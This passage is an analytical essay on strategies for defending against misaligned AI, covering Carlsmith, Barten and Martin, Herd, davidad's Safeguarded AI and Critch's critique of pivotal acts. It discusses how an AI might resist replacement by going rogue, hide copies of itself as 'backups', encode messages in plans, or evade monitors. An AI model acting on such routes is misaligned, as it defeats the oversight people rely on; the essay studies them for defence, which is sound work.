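Christiano does agree that AIs might remove people from power in an abrupt coup, with little chance to resist. He also agrees that if incredibly powerful unaligned AIs were already running on a server farm, people would have very little chance of keeping control. The small improvements have to come before that, while the AIs that could do harm can still be beaten.

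In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a longer list of such improvements. He describes two feedback loops. In one, AIs help build more capable AIs. In the other, safe AIs help people make the next generation safe, judge how dangerous it is, and hold back when necessary. He wants the second loop to outpace or restrain the first. He calls the result "a pivotal act by a thousand cuts" because it could come from a very large number of actions by many people and machines.

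The table sorts his examples by which quantity in the simple model they mainly lower: the number of attempts (*a*), the chance that an attempt yields a hostile AI (*m*), or the chance that such an AI beats the defences (*s*).

| Use of safe AI | Example | Mainly lowers |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Proposing ideas, running experiments, criticising the results | *m* |
| Evaluating risk | Testing models for dangerous abilities, forecasting | *m*, or *a* if developers hold back |
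| Hardening | Secure software, quick tests for new germs, tools that block manipulation | *s* |
| Monitoring | Spotting the activity of rogue AIs | *s* |
| Economic competition | Taking work and money that a rogue AI would want | *s* |
| Persuasion by evidence | Communicating the danger to the public and governments | *a* |
| Coordination | Negotiating deals and making promises easier to verify | *a* |
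| Enforcement | Monitoring built into chips, cyberattacks that shut down dangerous projects | *a* |

Three of these uses mainly reduce the number of attempts, so they are AI-assisted prevention. Carlsmith says that restraint remains extremely important even if AIs can do alignment research well, especially if the problem is hard. After joining the AI company Anthropic, he returned to restraint in an essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, in which he speaks only for himself. His work therefore supports the view that a lead is useful in many ways, but not the stronger view that a lead makes it unnecessary to stop anybody.

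A comment under *AI for AI safety* points out that humanity's survival depends on what every developer can build safely, not only on what one careful developer can. The leader's alignment research protects people from a careless rival only if the rival adopts it. Otherwise, the leader has to rely on hardening, monitoring and enforcement.

### Whether AI will be useful before it is dangerous

Carlsmith's plan works best in what he calls the "sweet spot", where AIs are capable enough to improve safety radically but can't take power from humanity, given the precautions people have taken. He suggests that if people can slow down only for a limited time, they should consider doing so in the sweet spot, where each month yields the most safety research. But he acknowledges that people may reasonably doubt that developers who rush to the edge of danger will slow down in time, and that earlier restraint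 might make later restraint easier by giving everyone practice.

The sweet spot may not exist, because an AI that understands computer security well enough to protect the world's networks may also be able to break into them. Even if it exists, people may pass through it too quickly to benefit. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* discusses the difficulty of stopping at a system that can do research on its own but is not yet much more competent than people. In Gan's scenario, the sweet spot would last for only part of an 18-month climb in AI capability.

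Carlsmith names two other ways the plan could fail even in the sweet spot. People may be unable to tell good safety research from bad, or AIs that want power may do poor work on safety while doing good work on everything else. Christiano thinks checking is much easier than inventing in almost every field. A commenter on a related post compares human checkers to preschoolers reviewing a million Einsteins. Who is right probably depends on the task. A patch that closes a security hole is easy to test, but a proof that a superintelligence will stay loyal rests on assumptions that people may be unable to judge.

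### What defenders may not do

Otto Barten and Sammy Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, ask whether AIs that do what their owners intend could stop an AI capable of taking over the world. Their essay, partly written with AI, presents arguments but no experiments, and they call their ratings of particular kinds of attack speculative. Its main contribution is to describe the rules that bind the defenders.

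A defensive AI has an owner who must obey the law and who is liable for what it does. A misaligned AI can copy itself onto any server it can break into, hire people with stolen money, and manipulate them into helping. It doesn't have to wait for anybody's consent. What the defenders may do depends on which institution they work for:

| Who runs the defensive AI | What it may do | Where it has to stop |
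|---|---|---|
| A security company | Protect its clients' own systems | Has few legal options on anyone else's machines |
| The police | Act against an AI that breaks the law | Before a crime, and at the border |
| The army | Act abroad under the law of war | Usually can't act against its own citizens, and may start a war |
| A secret service | Operate covertly at home or abroad | May cause a conflict if another state finds out |
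| An AI that has taken over the functions of a state | Anything the constitution allows | Needs a mandate that voters may refuse to give |

Suppose a company in another country runs a misaligned AI that hasn't broken any laws yet and is winning over officials by persuasion alone. A security company has no right to interfere with the AI, the police have no crime to investigate, and a military attack could start a war. The AI's owner can switch it off, but may refuse because they don't believe it is dangerous or because they want it to take over.

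The law also limits how much free energy safe AIs can use up. They can take over legal work but not theft or blackmail, so a criminal AI would still have a source of income. Barten and Martin add that an AI may not need much of an economic base to take over. Carlsmith doubts that safety work would achieve the most through economic competition.

Police forces work under similar handicaps and still catch most murderers in many countries. Barten and Martin list money, staff, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities as advantages that defenders have over outlaws. An official with a court order can walk into a data centre and disconnect the machine. Governments can also widen their powers in an emergency, though powers broad enough to stop any AI would also endanger citizens. The larger difference from ordinary crime is that society can survive some police failures. If a single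 success by a misaligned AI is fatal, even a short legal delay may matter.

Barten and Martin also imagine a case that ends well. A logistics AI passes every alignment test but has a hidden goal of gaining more control over its network. It hides copies of itself in neighbouring systems and describes them as backups. Security software detects unexplained encrypted traffic, a separate monitor detects that the AI is using too much computing power, and people isolate its servers before it can do more. The story has no value as evidence, since Barten and Martin chose the ending, but it identifies two requirements for such a defence: monitors that are independent of the AI, and people who act while all its copies are still on machines they can reach.

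Seth Herd, an AI safety researcher who commented on the essay, thinks defences of this kind would work against AGI but not against a superintelligence able to invent strategies no person would think of. He calls them a stopgap that would last months to years.

### If the worst actor moves first

In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Herd describes a danger that remains even if every AI does exactly what its owner says. If many people acquire AGIs that can improve themselves, sooner or later one of them will tell an AGI to hide, build factories that copy themselves, become more intelligent and take over. The AGI might do this underground or far from Earth. Each owner knows that the others could do the same, and Herd thinks the first to attempt this would probably win.

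His most important point is that the contest favors the ruthless because they are more willing to act first. Decent people wait because they are reluctant to turn the Moon into an arms factory or risk mass destruction. It therefore makes little difference that most owners are peaceful.

A commenter replied that the attacker would have far fewer resources than everyone else, and that the defenders can grow exponentially too. This is the strategy-stealing assumption again. Herd accepts that both sides can grow but doubts that they would start at the same time. If holdings double every three months, an attacker that starts a year early will have multiplied its own by 16 before anyone else begins. He also thinks physics gives attackers an advantage, because releasing a lot of energy in one place is much easier than building something that can withstand it. He regards the outcome as unknown.

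Another commenter doubted that an AI could expand in secret. Early self-improvement would probably mean doing research and planning training runs, which takes either a large cluster of commercial chips, which is hard to hide, or extremely precise manufacturing, which is hard to do at all. Herd answers that the danger begins later, when robots can run a factory without people, which he expects within ten years. This seems a fair answer, but if he is right, defenders have those years to prepare and to watch for factories with no acknowledged owner.

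A third reply was that if the first attack wins, a well-meaning AI owner could use the same power to prevent all other attacks. Herd agrees that the means would be the same, but fears that good people would delay because the act would be bloody, and that a worse person would act first. After the discussion he concluded that people could survive with a handful of superintelligences under a few governments, though not indefinitely. Although he began by supposing that alignment was solved, he now hopes that whoever controls the first AGIs will declare and enforce a worldwide moratorium, using as little force as possible.

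### Extortion

Strategy stealing works when one side's loss is the other's gain, but threats can leave both sides worse off. Suppose people hold 95 per cent of the world's resources, a misaligned AI holds 5 per cent, and either side could destroy everything. The AI threatens to do so unless people give it enough to bring its share up to 50 per cent. It gains 45 points if people give in, and loses 5 if they refuse and it carries out the threat. People could copy the strategy and demand the AI's 5 per cent, but they would be risking their 95.

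If people care only about their expected share, they should refuse when 95 × (1 − *r*) is greater than 50, where *r* is the chance that the AI would carry out its threat. This holds when *r* is below about 47 per cent. Real people would probably give in at a much lower *r*, because they would be risking their children's lives as well as their property. The richer side's wealth doesn't protect it here and even makes it a better target.

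The usual answer to extortion is to refuse every time, so that nobody has a reason to try it. A coalition of many governments would find this hard, because each would be tempted to make a private deal when its own cities were at risk. The policy also fails if the AI misjudges how firm the coalition is. A safer answer is to make sure that no AI can get hold of a pathogen or a missile.

### Deterring a misaligned AI

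A dominant group of safe AIs might not have to fight at all if a misaligned AI could see that it would lose. Let *p* be the AI's own estimate of its chance of winning. Let *v* be the value to it of staying peaceful, as a share of what victory would bring. If defeat would leave it with nothing, it attacks when

*p* > *v*.

The coalition can deter an unsafe AI by improving its defences, which lowers the AI's chance of winning (*p*), or by treating the AI better, which raises the share of what it wants that it can expect to get by staying peaceful (*v*). If that share is 30 per cent, the AI will attack only when it believes its chance of winning is above 30 per cent.

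Threatening to delete an AI won't deter it if it expects to be deleted anyway. Barten and Martin note that an AI in this position might reasonably prefer a small chance of success to certain defeat. They quote the philosopher Toby Ord, who says a model due for replacement within months may have to go rogue as soon as it has any chance of succeeding. Developers replace their models every few months, so *v* may be very low. If *v* is 2 per cent, and 50 such AIs each attack at odds only slightly better than that, the chance that at least one wins is about 64 per cent.

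Attacks at such poor odds would usually fail, and each failure would warn people and perhaps show them which defences to improve. A deterred AI gives no warning and can wait while its chances improve, so deterrence makes people safer only if the coalition's position improves faster than the AI's. Deterrence also requires the AI to judge its chances correctly. Barten and Martin think early misaligned AIs might be overconfident, or might want something much smaller than world power and not think about the consequences.

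Deterrence looks more promising against the people in Herd's scenario, who have homes and families to lose. Commenters on his post suggest that AGI owners could agree to share a rapidly growing economy, which would raise *v* for all of them, and that each owner's AGI would warn against a war nobody could win. Nine countries have nuclear weapons and have so far avoided nuclear war. Herd answers that an AGI might let its owner win without being destroyed in return, and that far more than nine people might end up with one. He can imagine a few AGI owners keeping the peace, but not if every angry teenager has an AGI.

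### Ninety-five per cent against five

Suppose that a coalition with safe AIs controls 95 per cent of the world's computing power, and a single misaligned system controls the other 5 per cent without anyone knowing that it is misaligned. The coalition is 19 times as strong. If both sides put everything into growth and grow at the same rate, the misaligned system still has 5 per cent at the end, as the strategy-stealing assumption predicts. Small changes to the story have large effects:

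| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| The coalition invests only a tenth of its resources | The hidden system's final share is about 34% |
| The hidden system doubles every three months and the coalition every six | It overtakes the coalition after about 25 months |
| It doubles every three months and the coalition doesn't grow | It overtakes after about 13 months |

The last two rows are hard to believe if growth means buying chips. To double four times, a system with 5 per cent of today's computing power would have to acquire another 75 per cent, and the owners of power stations and chip factories would surely notice. Better software is easier to hide. A 19-fold gain in efficiency would let the system match the coalition. That would take between 15 and 32 months at the threefold to tenfold yearly gains that researchers have estimated for training, and only if the coalition, with 19 times the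 resources for research, made no progress in the meantime.

Much therefore depends on how long the system can stay hidden. If the coalition's monitors have a 10 per cent chance of finding it each month, the system has a 28 per cent chance of staying hidden for a year. With a 25 per cent monthly chance of detection, that falls to about 3 per cent. After finding the system, the coalition may still need permission from an owner or a foreign government to stop it, but the coalition's 19 to 1 advantage is most useful once it knows where the system is.

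The system might not need to catch up, though. If designing a germ that kills nearly everyone takes 1 per cent of the world's computing power, the system already has enough, and a 95 per cent share helps only through defences prepared in advance, such as filters, vaccines and control of DNA orders. If monitors had a 10 per cent chance of detecting an attack each month, they would miss one that took three months to prepare 73 per cent of the time. So the outcome depends less on the 19-to-1 ratio than on whether the system has enough computing power for the least demanding fatal attack. Christiano's assumption fits a long competition for wealth and influence, while Herd's pessimism fits a world in which a small, well-hidden effort is enough to kill nearly everyone.

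The example also assumes that the coalition's AIs are safe. If they share training data and methods with the hidden system, they may have the same flaw. Extra computing power doesn't reduce that risk and probably makes it worse, since the flawed AIs would then control 95 per cent of the total instead of 5.

There may also be more than one hidden system. A coalition that wins 95 per cent of such contests will more likely than not have lost at least one after fourteen. It also has to keep its 95 per cent share while others remain free to build. It could do this by outspending everyone else for as long as the danger lasts, or by restricting who can buy advanced chips, which is a mild form of prevention.

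## Whether formally verified AI could make defence sufficient

Defenders who rely on AI need to know that their own AIs are safe, and testing can't fully establish this because nobody can test a system in every situation it will meet. Formal verification could do better in principle, since a proof covers every case that its assumptions allow. If people had such a proof for a very capable AI, they could trust it to defend them the first time they ran it.

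The most developed plan of this kind comes from David Dalrymple, a software engineer who usually writes as davidad. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, he looks for an AI system that "helps us ethically end the acute risk period" without creating worse catastrophic risks of its own. He later developed the plan under the name Safeguarded AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes the wider family of approaches it belongs to.

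### How the proposal works

In davidad's design, the most capable AI stays inside a sealed computing environment and never deals with the world directly. It can only propose plans, such as one for running a city's reservoir, and people use a plan only if it passes a mathematical check.

The first part is a world model, a formal description of how the relevant part of the world behaves. For the reservoir, it would describe how rain, pumps and valves change the water level. For the whole plan, it would cover everything from quantum chemistry to human society. AIs of roughly human ability would draft it from the scientific literature. In *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment*, which davidad proofread, Kolly and Segerie expect people to check the draft line by line.

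When nobody knows a probability, the model includes a range of values, and the check uses the worst one. For example, if the chance of a violent storm in any week is between 1 and 3 per cent, the check uses 3 per cent. The mathematical framework for this is called infra-Bayesianism.

The second part is a safety specification, which sets out what must not happen. The city might require that the chance of a flood stay below 0.1 per cent a week.

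The third part is the AI that practises in the simulated world and then proposes a plan. It might suggest keeping the reservoir nearly full, which would cause a flood in 5 per cent of storms.

The fourth part is the verifier, which requires a proof that the plan meets the specification. The full reservoir has a flood risk of between 0.05 and 0.15 per cent a week, so the verifier rejects it. A lower water level, at which only 2 per cent of storms cause a flood, has a risk of at most 0.06 per cent a week and passes. Clever AIs may help search for the proof, but a small program that people have verified checks it. A hostile AI could waste time but couldn't get a false proof accepted.

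Critics object that nobody can prove a failure rate of zero in the physical world. Martinez Suñe replies that the approach doesn't require this, because the specification may allow some probability of harm. The harder problem is that the proof applies to a model, which may not match the world. If experts are 95 per cent sure that the truth lies within the model's ranges, a plan with a proven risk of 1 per cent has an overall risk of up to 6 per cent. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) therefore recommends a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and hands control to a simpler backup system when they diverge.

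The plan would also expire after a fixed time, and people could change it at each renewal. Davidad prefers a shutdown timer to a shutdown button because an AI that gets no reward after its deadline has little reason to resist being switched off then.

A hostile AI in the box could still hide a message in the details of its plan. If only one plan meets the specification, the AI can either supply it or withhold it, which conveys at most one bit. If 1,024 plans would do equally well, its choice among them can convey ten bits. Comments by davidad suggest that two bits a day might be tolerable, though he hasn't worked out all the details for problems with many solutions.

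### What the specification would have to include

Human survival is harder to define than a flood. Davidad relies on what he calls the Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis rather than trying to write down everything people value. The hypothesis is that there is "a human-understandable set of features of finite trajectories" in the world model, where a trajectory is a history of the modelled world over some period. Each feature takes a value of 0 or less, and there must be reasonable confidence that "all these features being near 0 implies high probability of existential safety". It must also be feasible, with high probability, to hold them at 0 using "scientifically-accessible technologies".

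Kolly and Segerie give an analogy from davidad. Someone who knows nothing about music can still be confident that a concert won't damage their hearing if the sound stays below 80 decibels. A few crude limits might protect humanity in the same way, at least for the weeks or years it takes to find something better.

Davidad's main candidates for these limits are boundaries. A person normally affects the world through actions and learns about it through the senses. An AI violates the person's boundary if it affects them by bypassing or overwhelming these channels. Ordinary speech doesn't do this, but a deafening noise does. Davidad expects such limits to cover violence and pandemics but not cancer, which develops inside the boundary.

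Failing to help doesn't count as a violation either. An AI could respect every boundary while people died of thirst, so he adds a few positive goals, such as supplying clean water and keeping the atmosphere breathable.

The same gap matters even more when the threat comes from a rival's AI. If the specification covered only what the verified AI does, the AI could satisfy it by doing nothing while somebody else's AI killed everyone. Existential safety follows only if the features stay near 0 no matter who threatens them. A footnote to the hypothesis suggests that davidad intends this. He would count only the AI's own effects during an initial period while it builds "planetary-scale infrastructure", which implies that harm from other sources would count afterwards.

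But then the hypothesis assumes much of what the dispute over the fourth premise is about. Holding every feature at 0 is feasible only if the AI can protect people from every unsafe AI that others build, or can stop others from building one. A proof that the AI obeys its specification doesn't make either possible.

### What the verified AI would do

The original post calls for "an anti-AGI defensive TAI" (transformative AI) but doesn't describe the defence. Kolly and Segerie write that the parties to the project would choose a "pivotal process" for the AI to carry out, such as "nanobots everywhere or a very persuasive chatbot". So the early plan could have included very forceful measures, provided the parties agreed on them. Davidad also thinks people could safely specify some useful tasks, such as having robots install solar panels, but accepts that these "fall short of ending the acute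 risk period".

He is more direct in *A list of core AI safety problems*, where he replies to the objection that pivotal processes need dangerous capabilities: "Indeed, dangerous capabilities will be required." He doesn't think this calls for a single world government, but says the objectives would have to be "negotiated and agreed upon internationally".

Another problem on the list is that somebody else will deploy an unsafe superintelligence first, perhaps after stealing it. His answer is "effectively-global Compute Thresholds", which limit how much computing power anyone may use, together with the monitoring they need. He is proposing to prevent the rival's deployment, rather than let it happen and have the verified AI fight the rival system.

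The plan also needs rivals to wait while people carry it out. Kolly and Segerie estimate that the major laboratories would have to stop developing larger models for at least a year. Building the world model would require AIs that are close to AGI and probably already able to improve their own successors, so the slowest work would have to be done when the race is most dangerous. In their roadmap, much of which davidad wrote, the laboratories commit themselves by 2028 and an international consortium begins by 2029.

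*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* puts more weight on ordinary protection. It suggests uses such as bug-free software, trustworthy hardware, secure power and water supplies, and DNA screening combined with automatic antibody production. The approach is meant for AIs that might manipulate people or escape but can't discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. It therefore doesn't cover a superintelligence that invents an entirely new kind of attack.

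Some uses of formally verified AI would help people restrain developers by consent. For example, a laboratory could prove to a foreign inspector that its data centre had used no more than an agreed amount of computing power, without revealing what it had trained. Governments that distrust each other might accept such a proof more readily than a promise.

### The programme in 2026

Safeguarded AI became a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research. The programme has £59 million and runs until the end of 2027. In the first version of the programme's thesis, from early 2024, ARIA aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so help build a consensus that powerful AI should reach the world only through a "gatekeeper", the kind of check described above.

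The programme changed direction after AI advanced faster than its planners expected. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad says he no longer saw much value in paying a dedicated team to develop AI for the workflow, because he expected ordinary frontier models would soon have many of the necessary abilities. ARIA moved the £18 million meant for that work into tools for modelling and verification. Davidad has since become the programme's technical adviser, and Nora Ammann its director.

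Ammann also gives a political reason in the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026). She considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper "less likely" than before, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA's web page for the programme, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, adds that events have falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". This is a serious problem for the original idea, because a gatekeeper can't check the plans of an AI that anyone can download and run without one.

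ARIA is now backing eight projects with £22 million to find out whether AI can help prove the security of software and hardware in everyday use. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Their goals are worthwhile but much more modest than ending the acute risk period. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* explained the original plan, but one of its two writers concluded in a later review that the plan would probably not be ready in time, and regretted that after two years nobody had built even a toy version in a video game.

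### A world with no exploitable software

The new focus at least has a record of success. HACMS, an American military research programme, put formally verified software on real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter, and the software withstood sustained attempts to break in. The obstacle has been the labour of writing proofs, which AI is reducing. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* reports that the success rate of automated provers on one set of mathematical problems rose from 26 to 63 per cent in a year.

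Suppose this work succeeds completely. Every program that runs a power grid, a hospital, a weapon or a data centre comes with a proof that it has no exploitable flaw, and every machine runs the proven version. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software holes, an attacker would then find none, however hard it searched. The table lists some routes to catastrophe and how this would affect each one.

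| Route | Result |
|---|---|
| Hacking into power grids, water systems or weapons | Closed |
| Escaping from a developer's computers through a software flaw | Closed wherever the developer uses proven software |
| Stealing a model's weights over the internet | Closed, but an employee could still carry them out |
| Spreading through phones and home computers | Open, unless these count as critical |
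| Using stolen passwords, or bribing or deceiving staff | Open |
| Exploiting faulty or sabotaged chips | Open until people verify the hardware too |
| Releasing an engineered germ | Open |
| Persuading people to hand over power | Open |
| Misusing robots or weapons that people put under its control | Open |
| Running a misaligned AI on a developer's own chips | Open |

Even the routes that verification closes are closed only if the proofs' assumptions hold. Andrew Dickson, a critic of the approach, gives the example of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. The program was guaranteed to run as designed, but that did not rule out a short circuit or a crash. Likewise, a proof about a power station's software gives little assurance against a dangerous combination of commands that the specification omits.

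The last route in the table matters most for the claim about rivals. A careless developer owns the chips it uses, so it doesn't need to break into anything. Even perfectly secure computers would run its misaligned AI like any other program.

In the earlier illustration, one hostile AI appears each year and the defences fail one time in ten, which gives a ten-year risk of 63 per cent. If half of those failures would have come through software, closing that route lowers the risk to 39 per cent. If nine-tenths would have, the risk falls to about 10 per cent, a large improvement but still twice the 5 per cent target. These figures optimistically assume that an AI that can no longer hack its way to power won't try another way.

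Proven software could help more if nearly every attack requires the AI to escape the developer's computers, because sealing those computers would then also block attacks that use germs or persuasion. But careful developers are the most likely to use it. In the example with four careful developers and one reckless one, stopping the careful four lowered the ten-year risk only from 63 to 55 per cent, and perfectly containing their AIs can't lower it more than that. To do better, somebody would have to make the reckless developer use sealed computers too.

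### Whether proofs can cover biology and people

Closing more of the routes in the table would require proofs about living things. Dickson argues that people shouldn't expect a provably safe DNA synthesis machine, because predicting how dangerous a germ is would require simulating an entire human body molecule by molecule.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a guarantee can be cautious instead of precise. To show that a virus can't infect people, it is enough to check every pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells and confirm that none would let the virus in. This requires modelling only a patch of cell membrane about 200 nanometres across. The test would wrongly forbid some useful gene therapies, but it wouldn't need to predict how often a patient coughs. A fuller system would store antibodies against each dangerous protein, refuse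 to make DNA for which no antibody exists, and watch for outbreaks.

This is a good answer for viruses that infect people, if the protein models are reliable enough, but it doesn't cover every biological attack. Some bacteria do their damage without entering human cells, and a virus can destroy staple crops without infecting people. The screening also doesn't protect anyone from a laboratory that makes DNA on an unscreened machine. The post concedes that the full system is too hard for current technology.

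Other critics doubt that the method will work for anything so complicated. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls it "risible" to claim that people can specify and verify safety properties that matter. Another agrees that most of the plan is premature but thinks the part about software security is worth saving. A reviewer of Kolly and Segerie's post doubts that anyone could build and run a provably safe robot factory, which he considers about the minimum such an AI would have to do to be useful. Only working examples can settle the question, and so far the convincing ones are in software.

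People are harder to model than germs. A critic quoted in the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone would produce a cautious but still useful model of human psychology. For the reservoir, a range of possible storms was enough. But a person might do almost anything after talking to a very persuasive AI, so a bound that covers all of those actions would rule out nearly every conversation.

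The post accepts that the approach suits neither chatbots nor problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Davidad largely avoids the need for a model of how individuals behave. He suggests forbidding autonomous superhuman systems to communicate with people at all, with weaker AIs rejecting any proposed action that amounts to a meaningful message. The world model would also deliberately leave human behaviour uncertain, so that the AI couldn't find a plan that relied on steering people. He still calls the treatment of advertising and similar influence a "weak point" of his boundaries and would like other people to propose further safeguards.

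These measures protect people only if the AI's owner wants the measures to work. A commenter on *A list of core AI safety problems* asked about AI-generated propaganda powerful enough to drive everyone effectively insane. Davidad replied that his design prevents this from happening by accident, but that somebody could deliberately give the AI a detailed model of how people respond to language and get a plan full of manipulation. He puts that danger in the same category as a rival deploying an unsafe superintelligence first, and his remedy for both is to limit the computing power anyone can use.

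## Whether the leading developer should be the one to stop the others

A limit on everyone's computing power needs somebody to enforce it. The strong form of the claim gives this job to the leading developer, which would use its own AGI to stop its rivals. Critch attacked this idea in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), the first of two essays he wrote that year. He had heard the argument for it from dozens of people. It has three lines:

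1. AGI is dangerous and could cause human extinction unless its makers align it very carefully.
2. If the first group to develop AGI makes a safe one but allows other projects to continue, one of those projects will probably develop an unsafe AGI that causes extinction.
3. So the first group should use its AGI to build weapons that find and destroy the other groups' hardware.

Critch agrees with the first line. He also agrees with the second, but would change "the group allows" to "the world allows". The usual wording suggests that only the leader could stop a rival, but governments could too. He rejects the third line and denies that it follows from the other two.

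His reason is that a company on its way to AGI will probably develop other capabilities that surprise people. It can show these to influential outsiders who had thought them impossible or harmless, and who can then help bring in rules for everyone. For example, a company whose AI could break into a power grid might demonstrate this to the grid's operator and the government. The company would supply evidence and advice, and wouldn't have to shut anybody down by itself.

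One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Critch had conceded too much by accepting the second line, because a safe AGI with a lead might be able to contain the others. If it could, nobody would have to stop the rivals. The reader admitted that a cautious leader spends time on safety, so a less cautious project might overtake it.

Critch is right that the first two lines imply only that something must stop the other projects. The leader might still have to do it if nobody else will, which is what Critch's critics believe.

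### What the plan does before anyone carries it out

Much of Critch's first essay is about a company that merely intends to stop its rivals by force. He uses "force" to mean any method that violates, or threatens to violate, other people's property or the norms of public communication, even if nobody gets hurt. The company might wipe its competitors' data, send tiny robots to destroy their chips, or flood the public with machine-written campaigns against them. It might also show off a weapon and tell them to shut down "or else".

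Building the AGI could take years, and Critch expects the plan to do damage throughout. The company has to hire people who accept a hostile attitude to the rest of the world, and those people will find it hard to cooperate with outsiders in good faith. As the company grows, its staff know one another less well and begin to suspect that colleagues with different opinions want to betray the project. Critch adds in his second essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, that the chief executive would also have reason to fear the staff. An employee willing to break into other companies for the greater good might also leave with an AGI on a thumb drive and use it against their own employer.

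If the leading developer planned to stop its competitors, they would hear of the plan from staff who changed jobs. They would fear for their property and perhaps their physical safety, because an attack on a data centre can go wrong. They would therefore hurry to finish first and take more risks. If the leading developer obtained a powerful AI, its staff would feel pressure to use it before a competitor could stop them, when they most needed time to check it.

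These are predictions, and Critch has no example of a company that tried. He wrote in 2022 that successful laboratories such as OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to hold this philosophy, although he had met at least a dozen people who earnestly defended it. But the prediction about competitors requires few assumptions about psychology, since it would be strange for a company not to react if it expected a rival to destroy its computers.

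A commenter under the second essay argues that a company's attitude hardly matters. Once it has an aligned AGI, its staff will ask the AGI what to do, and the AGI will talk them out of a forceful act if there is a better way. Since rivals can foresee this, the plan shouldn't make them race. This argument holds only if the rivals trust that the AGI will be aligned, and with values they can accept. They also have to decide how fast to develop their own AI long before there is an AGI to ask.

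### A game with two developers

A short post, *Claim: Credible plans for a “pivotal act” may drive AI race dynamics*, models the worry about racing as a simple game. Two equally capable developers each choose whether to accelerate or hold back. An attempt to build a powerful AI has a chance *p* of killing everyone, which both developers value at −1. If neither accelerates, both get 0. The developer of the first safe AI gets *u*₁, and the other gets a smaller *u*₂.

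In the first version, whoever builds a safe AI immediately controls all further development, as after a pivotal act. Only one attempt counts, so the total risk is *p* even if both developers accelerate. If one accelerates, the other can't reduce the danger by holding back and would only lose its chance of coming first. Both accelerating is therefore always an equilibrium (neither gains by changing course alone), however little the developers care about who wins.

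In the second version, nobody stops anybody, and there are two attempts if both accelerate. Holding back now removes one of the two dangers, so both accelerating is an equilibrium only if

*p* < (*u*₁ − *u*₂) / (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + 2).

In either version, it is an equilibrium for both to hold back if *p* is greater than *u*₁ / (1 + *u*₁). The post's author used a computer for the algebra and warns that they did not check the results carefully, but these conditions are easy to confirm by hand.

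Suppose winning is worth 1 and seeing the rival win is worth 0.5. The outcome then depends on how dangerous each attempt is:

| Chance that one attempt kills everyone | If the first safe AI stops all others | If nobody stops the others |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Both accelerate; total risk 10% | Both accelerate; total risk 19% |
| 30% | Both accelerate; total risk 30% | One accelerates; total risk 30% |
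| 60% | Both accelerate (total risk 60%) or both hold back (no risk) | Both hold back; no risk |

So the game supports Critch only in part. If each attempt is fairly safe, a winner who stops everyone else lowers the total risk by preventing a second attempt. But the prospect of such a winner can lead both developers to race when neither otherwise would, if each attempt is very dangerous. Yudkowsky thinks attempts are very dangerous, so for anyone who shares his estimate, this result is a reason against having a laboratory plan a pivotal act.

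Fear of a rival's victory makes the race more dangerous even if no developer can stop another. Suppose each developer values a rival's victory at −0.5, because the winner might take or destroy what the loser owns. Both accelerate if the risk is below 50 per cent, and between 50 and 60 per cent they may either both accelerate or both hold back. If each attempt has a 40 per cent chance of killing everyone, both accelerate and the total risk is 64 per cent. With the earlier values, one developer would have held back and the risk would have been 40 per cent.

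In the game, both developers know the true risk, but a careless developer that believed it was 5 per cent would accelerate whatever the other did. The winner in the game also stops everyone else without any danger, but an AGI's attack on the world's hardware could go badly wrong.

### Emergency tools and pivotal processes

Critch wants humanity to have tools for destroying hardware in an emergency, such as devices that burn out electronics with a non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse. People could use them if an AGI escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible country built one unsafely, and they would do less harm than bombs. He calls this Idea A, for "alright". Idea B, for "bad", is that AGI developers should be the ones planning to build such tools.

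Governments or a laboratory could hold the same device for stopping an AI. If several governments kept pulse emitters near their large data centres, and the law set out who could fire them, a company whose AI got out of control would know in advance who could shut it down and on what grounds. If a laboratory kept the same devices in secret and let its AGI choose the targets, everyone else would have to worry about the laboratory's motives, and the laboratory would have to worry that the AGI was deceiving it.

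In his second essay, Critch extends the idea beyond emergencies. He still wants a pivotal outcome, a large change that puts humanity on a safer path, but wants many institutions to bring it about through what he calls a pivotal process. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes much more secure, and a network of pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI.

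This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it all, and a pivotal process if some companies designed the emitters, others secured the software, and each state installed the equipment on its own territory. Critch offers the system only as a placeholder and says it would need many more details and improvements to be adequate.

Critch thinks a process is safer because it changes the world piece by piece. It would also alarm people less than a laboratory's plan to change everything at once, and wouldn't require staff who think like villains. He concedes that it involves many coordination problems and doesn't predict that humanity will solve them. He agrees with Yudkowsky that no AI weak enough to be harmless could bring about such an outcome by itself, but takes this as a reason not to ask any single AI or company to try.

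### What the immune system would require

Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounds less frightening than his own example only because it is vague. He asked who would run the emitters and how they would monitor every computer in the world. He expected some countries to refuse monitoring, and asked what violence Critch would use against them, whether drones would kill leaders who objected, and how anyone could be sure that the resulting world dictatorship stayed friendly to its citizens. He said he had written "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such things are.

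Other commenters under *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* discussed whether an AI could hack the system. One, who builds hardware and software for a living, thought good design could make this very hard. In this design, the computers that inspect internet traffic could send only a fixed kind of alert to a central machine, and a person would review each alert before anything fired.

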